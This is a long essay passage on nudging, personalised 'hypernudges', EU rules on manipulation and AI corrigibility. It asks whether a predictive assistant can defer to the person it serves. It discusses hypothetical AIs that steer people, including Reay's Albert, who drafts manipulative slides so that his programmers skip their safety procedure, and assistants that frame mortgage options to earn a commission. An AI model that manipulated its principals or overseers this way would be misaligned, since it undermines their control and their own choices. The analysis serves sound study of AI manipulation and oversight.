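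Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies to such critics that nudges leave people free to choose, and that people always exercise agency within some choice architecture. Both points are true, but neither answers Hausman and Welch, who object to another agent using the architecture to get its way. Schmidt, in *Power to Nudge*, describes a political form of the same objection. Critics fear that nudges are too inconspicuous for citizens to control, which would give governments unchecked power.

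How objectionable steering is may depend on how the nudge works. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) says that many nudges "work best in the dark". For example, people often buy an expensive radio along with a new car, though they would never pay that much for one the next day. Once someone points this out, they try to be more consistent. For Bovens, this suggests that they were acting on a rule they don't endorse, and so not fully autonomously. He still accepts some nudges, but requires that a watchful person be able to spot each one. A customer can notice that a cafeteria puts the fruit first, for instance, whereas a viewer can't notice a subliminal message. He also worries that constant nudging could leave people less able to run their own lives, though he considers this an open empirical question.

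On the other side, the philosopher Neil Levy argues that nudges can give reasons. For example, Thaler and Sunstein suggest that employees may stay in a default plan partly because they assume someone thought about what suits most people. That inference is sensible if the employer is honest and competent. But an employee who stays only because they lost the form hasn't made that inference, so the same default can inform one person and bypass another's reasoning.

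Giving reasons doesn't remove the worry about control. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, accepts that people can reason well while someone nudges them, but points out that a designer can exploit this to lead them to the designer's own ends. In the same way, the risk-first presentation draws attention to a real reason for taking the fixed-rate loan, and the principal may weigh that reason well, but the assistant still decided which reason they would see first.

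### What foresight changes

Ivanković and Moles think that someone who arranges options and can predict their effects well is in a different moral position from someone who can't. They compare two cafeteria managers. Naïve Bill has just learned how one layout affects customers and tries it out. A customer can fairly complain, because Bill could have left his new knowledge unused. Carolyn knows the effect of every layout, including the one already there. If the same customer complains to her, she can answer that she had to pick some layout and would have known the effect of whichever one she picked.

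Ivanković and Moles add a third manager, James, who takes over a layout that staff put up by accident, without knowing its effects. It is nearly identical to Carolyn's, and he leaves it alone because he knows what it does. They see no moral difference between him and Carolyn. If they are right, an assistant with good foresight can't defend a presentation by saying that it was already there or that the assistant never thought about its effects. The assistant is responsible for those effects in either case, and people can still object to the direction in which it steers them.

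Carolyn can predict roughly how customers will choose as a group, but not what any particular customer will pick. Ivanković and Moles require only that she have a fairly good idea of the general effect. Current assistants are in her position when a wording has a large, well-established average effect, and are closer to Bill's position otherwise. An assistant with perfect prediction would be in Carolyn's position with every person it spoke to.

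Ivanković and Moles argue, more tentatively, that reliable prediction also shrinks the difference between intending an effect and merely foreseeing it. They cite experiments by Knobe in which people often treated a foreseen harm as intended. But they acknowledge that people usually didn't treat foreseen benefits that way. This suggests that participants' answers reflected blame at least as much as intention.

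Their case is stronger for responsibility than for aims. They discuss a manager who prominently displays food with added iron, which is good for most customers but dangerous for those with haemochromatosis, a condition in which iron builds up in the body. The manager is responsible for the harm but didn't want it, and so isn't morally equivalent to a manager who wanted those customers to fall ill.

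An assistant's aims also affect outcomes over many decisions. Suppose two assistants use the mortgage presentations from earlier, and both know that 70 percent of people choose the variable-rate loan when price comes first and 30 percent when risk comes first. One assistant starts with whatever the principal asked about, while the other earns a commission on variable loans and always starts with price. When a principal asks about price, both assistants give the same presentation and predict the same result. But if half of all principals ask about price and half about risk, 50 percent of the first assistant's principals take the variable loan, compared with 70 percent of the second's.

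Steering a person for their own good, rather than for a commission, is still a problem if the assistant is meant to defer to them. Hausman and Welch say that exploiting flaws in people's judgment "aims to substitute the nudger's judgment" for their own. Libertarian paternalists can accept that in some cases, since their standard is the person's welfare, but deference excludes it by definition. If the principal has said that they want predictable payments, an assistant that mentions the payment risk first is acting on a view they have stated. But if it does so only because it thinks the fixed-rate loan is wiser, it has stopped deferring, even though the principal could still have picked the other loan.

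## What changes when the presentation is personalised and continuously adjusted?

The cafeteria managers Bill and Carolyn each had to pick one layout for all their customers. Software can show each customer a different layout and change it as they respond. The legal scholar Yeung (2016) named this practice in *'Hypernudge'*. A *hypernudge* is a nudge personalised with data about an individual and continually adjusted to their responses.

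### How the loop works

Yeung's main example is navigation in Google Maps. The app repeats five steps throughout a journey:

1. It collects data on where the car is and how traffic is moving.
2. It predicts how long each route would take.
3. It presents one route as a suggestion.
4. It observes whether the driver follows it.
5. It updates the suggestion from the car's new position, and the driver's movements add to the data behind other people's routes.

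Drivers can ignore a navigation app's directions, just as they can take a speed hump at full speed. But a speed hump is fixed and slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle, whereas the app immediately suggests a new route when a driver ignores its directions.

Google Maps is easy to accept because the driver chooses the destination, whereas the company chooses the goal of a social media feed. When Yeung was writing, the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day and looked at about 300, so the ranking largely determined which posts they saw. People who clicked on more photos were shown more photos. Facebook earned more from advertising the longer people stayed, so it profited from holding their attention even when that didn't benefit them.

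A fixed default is much easier to criticise than a personalised one. When an employer enrols everyone in the same pension plan, employees can compare their experiences, a union can object, and researchers can measure the effect. But two people who complain about their personalised feeds may have seen different things. To criticise the whole system, an outsider has to study the rule that generates all the presentations, and Yeung points out that companies typically protect such algorithms as trade secrets.

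Personalisation can also let a presenter steer choices where a uniform presentation could not. Suppose an online shop wants to sell its own brand of headphones and can open the page with either the price or the customer reviews. Suppose also that half of its customers choose the shop's brand 70 percent of the time when the price comes first and 30 percent when the reviews do, while the other half react the opposite way. If everyone sees the same page, 50 percent choose the shop's brand, whichever comes first. If the shop knows how each customer reacts, it can show each one the more effective page and raise this to 70 percent.

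The shop can find out a customer's type by watching similar purchases. Each purchase indicates the true type 70 percent of the time, and the shop picks the type that most of the purchases indicate.

| Earlier purchases observed | Chance that the shop identifies the type | Chance that the customer chooses the shop's brand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 9 | 90% | 66% |
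| Type known for certain | 100% | 70% |

Even one earlier purchase helps the system predict a person's reactions, but continuous adjustment depends on frequent decisions. Most people rarely take out a mortgage, so for that decision the system has to rely on what it learned from other kinds of decisions. Asano and colleagues found that a person's record in one task only modestly improved predictions in another.

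### Profit and hidden influence

Companies have a financial reason to build such loops. In 1999, the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar used the term "market manipulation" for the way firms exploit people's mental shortcuts, for example by charging $9.99 because it seems closer to $9 than to $10. Calo (2014) calls this "nudging for profit" in *Digital Market Manipulation*. Hanson and Kysar also thought competition would spread the practice, since firms that refused to exploit biases could lose out to those that did.

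Calo adds that digital firms can find, and even trigger, the weaknesses of a particular person rather than of people in general. He imagines a doughnut shop that texts someone who is trying not to snack at the moment they are least likely to resist. (He draws on research suggesting that willpower runs down during the day, which has since done badly in large replications, so good timing may be harder than he assumed.)

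In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) argue that being hidden is what makes an influence manipulative. They compare two ways of influencing someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one, friends parade martinis in front of the person, who knows what they are doing and can weigh the temptation like any other, so the decision is the person's own. In the other, friends who want the person to stay sober post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person is likely to see them. The person may decide better as a result, but Susser and colleagues call this manipulation because the friends steered the decision in secret.

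This account covers accurate information, so it applies to framing. Sunstein objects that nobody can say how much an influencer must reveal. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers needn't know the psychology behind a picture on a cigarette packet, as long as their ordinary assumptions about why it is there are right. By this test, an assistant that opens with the price because the principal asked about it isn't hiding its reason. If it does so to earn a commission, it is manipulating the principal unless they know that is why.

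Susser and colleagues think targeting makes manipulation worse. Uber told drivers who tried to log off that they were close to an arbitrary earnings goal. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because it was neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would worry if Uber secretly matched the goals to a driver's upcoming bills.

Their definition leaves out influence that nobody means to hide. On this view, an assistant that foresees the effect of a presentation but picks it for another reason is not manipulating anyone. Other philosophers doubt that manipulation has to be hidden. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation is sometimes hidden but always careless, meaning that the manipulator doesn't care whether the influence shows the other person good reasons. That criterion would cover an assistant that picks whatever earns it a commission, even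 if it admits doing so.

Yeung argues that a company can't justify this influence by saying that users agreed to it in the terms of service. She says hardly anyone reads them, and cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person encounters online would take 244 hours a year. She also argues that people who agree to share their data haven't agreed to let the company deceive them.

A firm can also nudge people to reveal more than they intended, then use what it learns to improve the next nudge. Susser and colleagues describe this practice, which Calo calls disclosure ratcheting.

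### How new is this?

The economist Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, argues that much of the description of hypernudges also fits ordinary nudges. Personalisation doesn't require big data. One American programme sent high-school students text messages about their applications for student aid, worded according to whether they had started, partly completed or finished the form. The programme needed only an automated text service and a short script. Hiddenness isn't unique to hypernudges either, and Mills cites several studies in which ordinary nudges still worked when people knew about them.

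What Mills does find new is the speed of the feedback. He defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", and thinks they place three burdens on people:

- Avoidance: an ordinary nudge ends when the person declines it. Someone who refuses to become an organ donor does not have an official chasing them down the street to ask for just the kidneys. A hypernudge, by contrast, follows the person and tries again. Mills quotes Lanzing's point that people cannot opt out "without quitting the service altogether".
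- Understanding: the system may use thousands of variables and change often. Even if users could set how much a feed weighs "similarity" to earlier posts, they still might not know how the company measures it.
- Experimentation: the system has to try things on people to learn what works. TikTok, for example, sometimes shows users videos they may not like, to find out more about them.

The burden of avoiding repeated nudges matters even when each one is weak. If one in ten of the people still refusing give in at each prompt, 41 percent will have given in after five prompts and 65 percent after ten. In practice, the total would rise more slowly because the people who hold out are probably more stubborn.

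The same feedback can help a person. A uniform nudge helps some people and harms others, which Sunstein calls the problem of heterogeneity. Mills cites a study by Beshears and colleagues in which a message meant to encourage saving failed for a minority, who took it as permission to spend more now. A personalised system could avoid showing those people the message.

In 2013, Thaler and Tucker proposed *choice engines*, software that uses data about a person's needs to help them compare options. Sunstein has since argued that AI could make choice engines much more useful by supplying missing information and correcting for biases such as the neglect of future costs. An engine might show a particular driver what each car would cost them in fuel over ten years. Sunstein wants people to stay free to reject the advice, since they care about different things. He also warns that choice engines may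 have biases of their own, and that companies could use them to exploit consumers.

An engine helps a person act on their own view when it adds up costs they already care about. If it decides which of their choices are mistakes, it needs a standard for what counts as a mistake, so Sugden's objection applies. More data about the person won't necessarily supply that standard, because the data record choices they made under earlier framings.

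### What a conversational assistant adds

A navigation app picks among routes and a feed picks mainly among existing posts, but a conversational assistant writes the presentation itself. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) suggests this may tighten the feedback loop. The assistant can change its emphasis or restate an argument to meet the person's latest objection. People also tell it things they would not reveal by clicking, such as why they disliked a suggestion or what they are afraid of. An assistant with memory can use all this in later conversations.

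Li and colleagues imagine someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each answer may be kind and plausible, so a reviewer who read only one would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions, the assistant might learn which explanation the person accepts and keep offering it, until the alternatives become harder for them to consider.

This is an illustration, and Li and colleagues present the tighter loop as a hypothesis. They add that repeated use can also support people and help them learn. Effects may differ widely between people. In one study they cite, social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some adolescents and worse for others, and made little or no difference for the rest.

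Conversation also has an advantage over a feed or a speed hump, because the principal can ask for the case against the variable-rate loan, or why the assistant began with the price. The answers are only a partial safeguard, since the assistant composes them too. A second adviser would be a better check, but Li and colleagues note that a general-purpose assistant can connect advice on topics that people used to take to separate services or relationships. A principal who relies on it for everything may never hear the options described another way.

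*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a design proposal for AI in virtual and augmented reality, accepts that choosing what to show people is not neutral and proposes that they be able to inspect and revise the choice. This is fairly simple when the options are a few settings on a screen. It is harder when the assistant writes a new text every time, because people never see the other versions it could have written.

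The loop becomes harder to interpret if choices do not simply reveal what people want. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people partly form their preferences through interaction. After making a choice, people often come to value the option they picked more and the one they rejected less, especially if their first preference was weak or uncertain. What people say they want may also depend on how the question is worded or on whether they have to choose, rate or price the options. An assistant that asks whether the principal cares more about a low price or steady payments may therefore help to form the preference it records.

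An assistant can create a lasting pattern without trying to. Suppose the principal makes a series of similar borrowing decisions and always reacts as in the mortgage example. To be relevant, the assistant opens with the main attraction of whichever kind of loan they took last time. It puts the price first after a variable loan and the risk first after a fixed one. The principal then chooses the same kind of loan again 70 percent of the time, compared with half the time under the side-by-side presentation. The record would suggest a fairly steady taste for one kind of loan, although the assistant's presentations produced all of the steadiness. If the principal also grows fonder of whatever they chose, they will develop a real preference for that kind of loan.

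### What European law covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if several further conditions hold:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
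- It leads them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

An effect is enough to meet the first condition, so a developer can't escape the ban just by showing that nobody intended the distortion. In its non-binding 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The Commission also counts financial harm, but it excludes lawful persuasion, such as personalised recommendations that are open about how they work and leave users in control.

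The ban could therefore apply to an assistant that talks an anxious principal into a ruinous loan by exploiting their fears. It probably wouldn't apply to the accurate price-first presentation of an ordinary mortgage, even if the assistant chose it for the commission, because the principal gets all the facts and may suffer no significant harm. The condition about what the person would "otherwise" have decided also needs a baseline. If the risk-first and side-by-side presentations lead to different decisions, a court would have to decide which one is the baseline.

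Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in ways that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not require significant harm. The article mentions giving some choices more prominence, repeatedly asking people to reconsider, and making it harder to leave a service than to join. It exempts practices that the EU's data-protection law or its directive on unfair commercial practices covers. It also applies only to online platforms, which store information for their users and spread it to the public, as social networks and marketplaces do. An assistant that answers one person in private probably falls outside that definition.

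The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive covers what businesses do to consumers, including through an assistant. Even correct information can be misleading under the directive if the overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer and change what they decide to buy. A test based on the average consumer suits a uniform presentation better than a personalised one. To address this, the Commission's 2021 guidance allows authorities to judge a highly personalised practice from the viewpoint of the one person it targeted.

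On 11 November 2026, the Commission proposed to replace this directive with a Digital Fairness Act. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the proposal would turn the directive's substance into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty specific obligations. It would ban dark patterns, which The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) describes as design tricks that push people into decisions they might not otherwise make. One example is a false claim that a product has almost sold out. Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) reports that the proposal also includes an off switch for addictive features.

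None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council had not taken positions when the Commission published the text. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, the legal scholars Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) leave open whether the Act would protect people well enough against AI agents and personalised prices.

A blacklist can ban false claims of scarcity because they are misleading whoever sees them. When an assistant chooses the order in which to present accurate facts to one person, that order has no comparable feature for a blacklist to describe. Current rules allow it unless it deceives that person, puts undue pressure on them or materially impairs their ability to decide.

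## Does a stated view still count if the assistant in effect selected it?

An assistant could obey all of these rules and still know what the principal will say before asking. Suppose it shows the price first, foreseeing that the principal will then ask for the variable-rate loan, and arranges that loan when they do. The assistant has done what they asked, but it is less clear that it has deferred to them, because another accurate presentation would have led them to ask for something else.

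### Does prediction make manipulation unavoidable?

Douglas Reay's post *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, is an early statement of the problem. In it, an AI called Albert wants his programmers to let him improve himself faster because a rival AI is about to overtake him. He prepares accurate, neutral slides, then predicts that the programmers will respond by following their agreed safety procedure. So he drafts a second set that uses phrases from horror films they have seen and exploits their poor grasp of exponential growth. He predicts that this set would get them to agree at once.

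One commenter argued that even the neutral slides would be manipulative. The commenter wrote that anyone who can reliably predict your actions "cannot help but manipulate you", because whatever they tell you will influence you in a way they know about. On this view, choosing slides over plain text is manipulation if the AI knows that people would respond differently to each.

That argument goes too far. Someone who shouts that the building is on fire knows that you will leave, but nobody would call the warning manipulation. If we did, the word would no longer distinguish the warning from what Albert does with the horror films. The argument also fails when steering power is zero, because the principal then takes the same loan however the options are presented.

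The weaker claim that an assistant with good forecasts can't plead ignorance of its influence still holds. This matters because deference makes a difference mainly when the assistant and the person disagree. Another commenter under Reay's post pointed out that Albert's programmers need him to listen precisely when they disagree with him. If he manipulates them into sharing his opinion, he might as well remove himself from their control.

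### The valet and the officer

AI safety researchers usually discuss this under the name *corrigibility*, which Stuart Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* (2018) roughly defines as helping users while keeping them in control. In his main example, an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet can change who inherits by putting good or bad photos of one grandnephew on top. Armstrong calls this clearly manipulative. It would be better to bring a representative selection, and perhaps better still to ask the billionaire what he wants to judge by and choose photos relevant to that.

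In Armstrong's harder version of the case, the billionaire says he cares only about whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. Should the valet coax him? If not, should he still include photos that show flattery? And what if only manipulative tactics would get the billionaire to admit it?

The billionaire might also be going senile and want help deciding as he would have in his prime, but misremember what he was like then. The valet would have to choose whether to serve the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was. In a final version, the billionaire wants to leave everything to a good charity but has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The valet could emphasise low administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or steer him towards health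 or animals. Each approach would fit the billionaire's half-formed values, but each could leave him with different values.

In September 2018, Armstrong added a case with higher stakes. Its main character is named after Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Armstrong's Petrov has decided not to report a possible attack because its pattern looks unlikely. His corrigible AI asks if he needs any advice. He decides that he does, and asks for documentation about malfunctions in computer detection.

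There are only a few minutes, so the AI must start with one of two introductory texts. After text A, Petrov will warn his superiors, which may set off a nuclear war. After text B, he won't. If the AI says that it can't answer, Petrov will also warn them, because the conversation has disrupted his thinking. He would not have warned them if the AI had stayed silent from the start, but it can no longer do that because it has already offered help. Armstrong assumes that the AI can predict all of this.

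### From methods to outcomes

Some methods are plainly incompatible with deference. Armstrong lists tricking people, threatening them, emotionally abusing them and giving them slanted or incorrect information. He thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid these from examples, but argues that banning them is pointless if the AI can lead people to the same views by more pleasant means. He imagines an AI that can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable one-hour conversation, for which no list of forbidden methods would be complete.

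Armstrong concludes that we have to define corrigibility by its outcome, which means comparing what the AI has led someone to do, believe or value with an ideal version of that result. To make the comparison, the AI needs a theory of the person's true values. The theory can be incomplete. For example, it might specify only a range of acceptable outcomes, or specify that the person should value whatever is in a certain safe without listing the contents. But the AI would still have done almost all the work of finding out what the person values, so deference would add little, and Armstrong asks why the AI should not then simply pursue those values.

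The first part of this argument is stronger than the second. If an AI can produce any decision by acceptable methods, a ban on bad methods leaves the decision to the AI. But designers could restrict the AI's reasons for choosing one acceptable method over another instead of setting a standard for outcomes.

An outcome standard also depends on having the right theory of what the person values. Suppose the valet is wrongly convinced that the billionaire values flattery. If he arranges the photos to suit that theory, the billionaire may write a will that seems to confirm it. One reason to defer to people is that their answers can show that the assistant has misunderstood them, but answers the assistant has arranged can't do this.

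Armstrong still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility could be useful "training wheels" while people work out how to build an AI that understands and respects human values. But he says that, at best, they turn the AI's manipulation into a random walk instead of a process with a goal.

### Choosing a text for its features

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, whose ideas about corrigibility Armstrong was criticising, replied that Petrov has preferences about texts as well as about missiles. He wants a text that makes true claims, gets to the point quickly and engages with his sympathies in a way he endorses. Christiano thinks the AI should defer to Petrov through effect-blind presentation, which means choosing a text by such features without reasoning backwards from what Petrov will decide.

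Christiano's reason is that people choose how to deliberate in the same way. Petrov can't choose a text based on the conclusion it will lead him to, because if he already knew which conclusion he wanted, he wouldn't need the text. He picks what looks like a good way to think about the problem, and endorses the conclusion because he endorsed the way he reached it.

Armstrong answered that people's preferences about how to deliberate are no more consistent than their other preferences. The same problem arises when people choose their own presentations. He argued that if neither Petrov nor the AI looks at the conclusion, it may drift at random, or hidden pressures within the definition of a good text may determine it. Christiano disagreed, saying that people often think about a problem without knowing the answer, and the result isn't random because they are trying hard to get it right.

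Christiano's proposal works well when one text is clearly better. If text A describes the wrong radar system, the AI should show text B, and Petrov would agree with that choice whatever he went on to decide. The proposal gives less guidance when each text is better in a different way.

Suppose the principal asks for a comparison of the two mortgages that is short and easy to check. The assistant gives the price-first version 9 out of 10 for brevity and 6 for ease of checking, and the side-by-side version 5 and 9. If ease of checking has weight *w* and brevity has weight 1 − *w*, the side-by-side version wins when

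9*w* + 5(1 − *w*) > 6*w* + 9(1 − *w*),

which means when *w* is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, the assistant shows the price first and the principal has a 70 percent chance of taking the variable loan. With a weight of 0.6 on ease of checking, it shows the loans side by side and the chance is 50 percent. The principal never mentioned weights. An assistant that sets them after looking at its forecasts is steering. If it always uses equal weights, it isn't steering, but the principal's wishes haven't settled the matter either.

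An effect-blind assistant also can't ignore every effect, because a text is clear only if its reader will understand it. It has to predict what the principal will understand while ignoring what they will decide. This seems workable for mortgages. The assistant can predict whether the principal will be able to say what each loan would cost if interest rates rose by two percentage points, without considering which loan they would then prefer.

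Petrov's case is harder. If text A is slightly better, an effect-blind AI will show it to him even though it foresees a possible nuclear war, which is roughly why Armstrong wants the AI to consider outcomes. Readers suggested two alternatives. The AI could predict what Petrov would tell it to do in such a situation if someone asked him when nothing was urgent, and do that, though his answer would depend on the wording of the question. Or, if it is true, the AI could tell him that the texts are inconclusive and won't help, which, unlike a bare refusal, gives him some information about the evidence. If neither option is available, it may be right for the AI to steer him, but it would then be putting the prevention of a war above deference.

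### A second chooser

Another commenter on the Petrov case compared it with the problem of free will. If people can make real choices even when someone could predict them, then Petrov makes a real choice after reading either text. But if the AI picks the text for its predicted result, it is also choosing between a future in which Petrov decides to warn his superiors and one in which he decides not to. If the AI ignores the prediction, the commenter argued, Petrov alone chooses the outcome.

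This explains how an assistant can fail to defer even when the principal makes a genuine decision. Suppose an assistant shows the price first to earn a commission, when it would otherwise have shown the loans side by side. If showing the price first pushes the principal toward the same loan every day, the assistant's choice changes which loan the principal takes on 20 days in 100.

Even when an assistant ignores its forecasts, the rule it uses to pick texts affects the result, and someone wrote that rule. The commenter's conclusion that the principal alone chooses the outcome therefore holds only if the rule's author ignored the forecasts too.

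### Motive and disclosure

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied under Armstrong's post that corrigibility is also about the AI's motivations. He would accept nearly all the ways of teaching the billionaire about charities, as long as the AI had no ulterior motive. For example, the AI may emphasise administrative costs because it has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not because this would make the charities easier for it to evaluate. Ideally, Shah added, the AI would mention every approach that it expects could convince the billionaire and ask which one he would endorse.

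A mortgage assistant following this advice would tell the borrower that they will probably choose the fixed-rate loan if they think about the risk first, and the variable one if they think about the price first. The borrower would then learn that their preference isn't settled, which they wouldn't have learned from any of the three presentations. They could ask for both versions, or take another week to think. But the disclosure is also a presentation, and knowing about a nudge doesn't always stop it from working.

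Motives are also hard to check. Christiano suggested asking the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation. If it says it wants to get him to believe something, he can tell it to stop. If it lies, he can ask related questions until he notices an inconsistency. To keep up the deception, the AI would need an elaborate web of lies, which would leave little doubt about which side of the line it was on. Armstrong replied that it is trivial to mislead people with truthful answers. It "wouldn't even be a lie" for the valet to say that he is trying to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities.

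An assistant has less room for evasion when asked whether it would have presented the options differently if its forecasts of the person's reactions had been reversed. If it put the price first to earn a commission, it must either lie or admit that it chose that order because of the forecast.

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants to remove the other motives. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding objective is to empower the people in charge of it to guide, correct and control it. Harms told Rob Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that such an AI would defer entirely to its operators and have no views about how the world ought to be. It would lack the usual reasons for steering, since it would have no commission to earn and no opinion about which loan is wiser. But it would still have to show the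 principal one thing before another, and having no preference between the loans wouldn't help it choose which to show first. According to the interview, essentially no empirical work had tested the idea by then.

Harms also needs to say what manipulation is. In 2024 he tried to define it mathematically by comparing the person's values after the AI acts with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He noted that penalising every difference would discourage the AI from talking to people about the history of philosophy. When a reader pressed him, he conceded that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them. This supports part of Armstrong's argument, but Armstrong thought a theory of true values was necessary, which is much more than a rough understanding developed along the way.

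### Small errors

The computer scientist Wei Dai, also replying under Armstrong's post, imagined a well-meaning AI that openly tells Christiano he should probably value something he doesn't value now, and offers to set out the arguments for and against. The AI is honest, but it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to make those arguments easy to understand also happen to make them very convincing. Christiano could ask it many questions, get honest answers, notice nothing wrong and still end up with a mistaken value.

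Dai then took up Armstrong's question of whom the AI should be corrigible to. Christiano had hoped that corrigibility would be self-correcting, because a roughly corrigible AI would help people fix its remaining faults. Dai objected that if the standard is the user's original views, nothing pushes the AI back towards them once it has changed the user's mind, and that if the standard is the user's current views, the AI can change the standard by changing the user's mind.

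Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in ways they want, leaving them no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way, which can also go wrong. Dai replied that small errors about what people want could compound, and that many people have little idea how they want their values to change. Christiano agreed this was a real problem but thought it less urgent than alignment. He also found it plausible that AI will do less to change people's values in ways they don't endorse than changes in work, schooling, family and religion have done over the last few centuries. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than other technologies, because most conversations between people may eventually pass through it.

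How much small errors add up depends on whether they point the same way and whether anything pulls the person back. Suppose each conversation moves the person's attitude to variable loans by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale. After 400 conversations, the typical drift is 0.1 × √400 = 2 points if the direction is random, but 40 points if it is always the same, even though no single conversation would look suspicious.

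Suppose that between conversations the principal also moves 5 percent of the way back to their original attitude, perhaps because they talk to friends. The drift then levels off at about 2 points, where the pull back (5 percent of 2) equals the push of 0.1. An assistant that defers only to the principal's current view provides no such pull. Dai's worry is therefore most serious for people who get most of their advice from one assistant, or from several with the same bias.

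### When is a view a person's own?

The principal's view may be their own even if the assistant selected it. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked whether people want to be moved by the desires that move them. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants not to be moved by that desire, while a willing addict is happy to act on it. After the price-first presentation, the principal wants the variable loan. Frankfurt would count that desire as theirs if they are content to let the starting price decide, but not if they wish a low price tempted them less.

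Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how someone came to endorse a desire. An assistant that predicts well could therefore always pass his test by finding a presentation that makes the principal both want a loan and feel content with their reasons for wanting it.

John Christman argued in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) that the history does matter. Roughly, he counts a desire as a person's own if they did not resist the way it developed, or would not have resisted had they paid attention to it. They must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception, and nothing may be inhibiting their reflection. The principal probably won't mind learning that they saw the price first because they had asked about it, but they probably will mind if the reason was that the assistant earns a commission on variable loans, even though the page and their decision are the same in both cases. The test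 works only if the principal learns the assistant's actual reason, and the assistant may be the one describing it.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele compares two philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth was more relaxed until brainwashers, acting for her dean, gave her values like Ann's overnight. Mele says that Beth isn't autonomous with respect to her new values, because the brainwashing bypassed her ability to control her own mental life. He also thinks autonomous people need beliefs that allow informed deliberation. None of the three mortgage presentations bypasses the principal's reasoning, and all contain the same facts, so by Mele's conditions the principal could choose either loan autonomously.

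*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* starts its search for a definition robust enough to use in an AI from the idea that everyday ideas about manipulation may depend on everyday ideas about free will. Philosophers of free will also discuss cases of manipulation. In *Living Without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom describes four versions of a murder by a Professor Plum. In the first, neuroscientists directly control Plum's reasoning. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life, and in the third, his community trained him strictly as a child. In the last, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first version, and that no difference between the versions is large enough to make him responsible in the last.

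Mele later added the case of Diana, a goddess in a deterministic world. She creates a particular zygote because she foresees that it will grow into Ernie, a man who will do a certain thing thirty years later. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism can reply that Ernie acts freely, because he reasons as well as he would have if the same zygote had formed by chance.

Diana resembles an assistant with total steering power. Even if Ernie is free, Diana did not defer to him, because she made sure he would do what she wanted. The assistant's selection does not reduce the principal's ability to reason, since they would have compared the loans just as carefully if they had come across the price-first page by accident. But even if the principal decided freely and the view is their own by Frankfurt's or Mele's standard, the assistant did not defer to them, because it chose which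 of their possible views they would hold. Christman's test comes closest to detecting this, because the principal's reaction can depend on why the assistant chose the presentation.

### How much deference is possible?

If steering power is zero, deference means acting on what the principal asks for, and the assistant's forecasts make no difference.

When the assistant has moderate steering power, what the principal says depends partly on them and partly on the presentation they saw. If the mortgage framings always push the same way, the principal would choose the variable loan whatever the framing on 30 days in 100, and the fixed one on another 30. The table gives the chance that a request was made on one of those days, when the presentation made no difference.

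| Presentation | If the principal asks for the variable loan | If the principal asks for the fixed loan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-first | 30 of 30 days (100%) | 30 of 70 days (43%) |
| Side-by-side | 30 of 50 days (60%) | 30 of 50 days (60%) |
| Price-first | 30 of 70 days (43%) | 30 of 30 days (100%) |

A request that goes against what the presentation favored is therefore stronger evidence of what the person wants. If seeing the price first pushed them toward the variable loan and they still ask for the fixed one, the assistant can take the request at face value. If they ask for the variable loan, the assistant has no right to overrule them, because that would replace their answer with its own guess. But it has good reason to make sure they have thought about the risk before they sign.

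With total steering power, the presentation determines the person's answer on all 100 days. The assistant learns nothing from hearing the answer, because it already knew what the answer would be when it chose the presentation. When it acts on the answer, it carries out its own selection, so it can defer to the person only in how it chooses the presentation.

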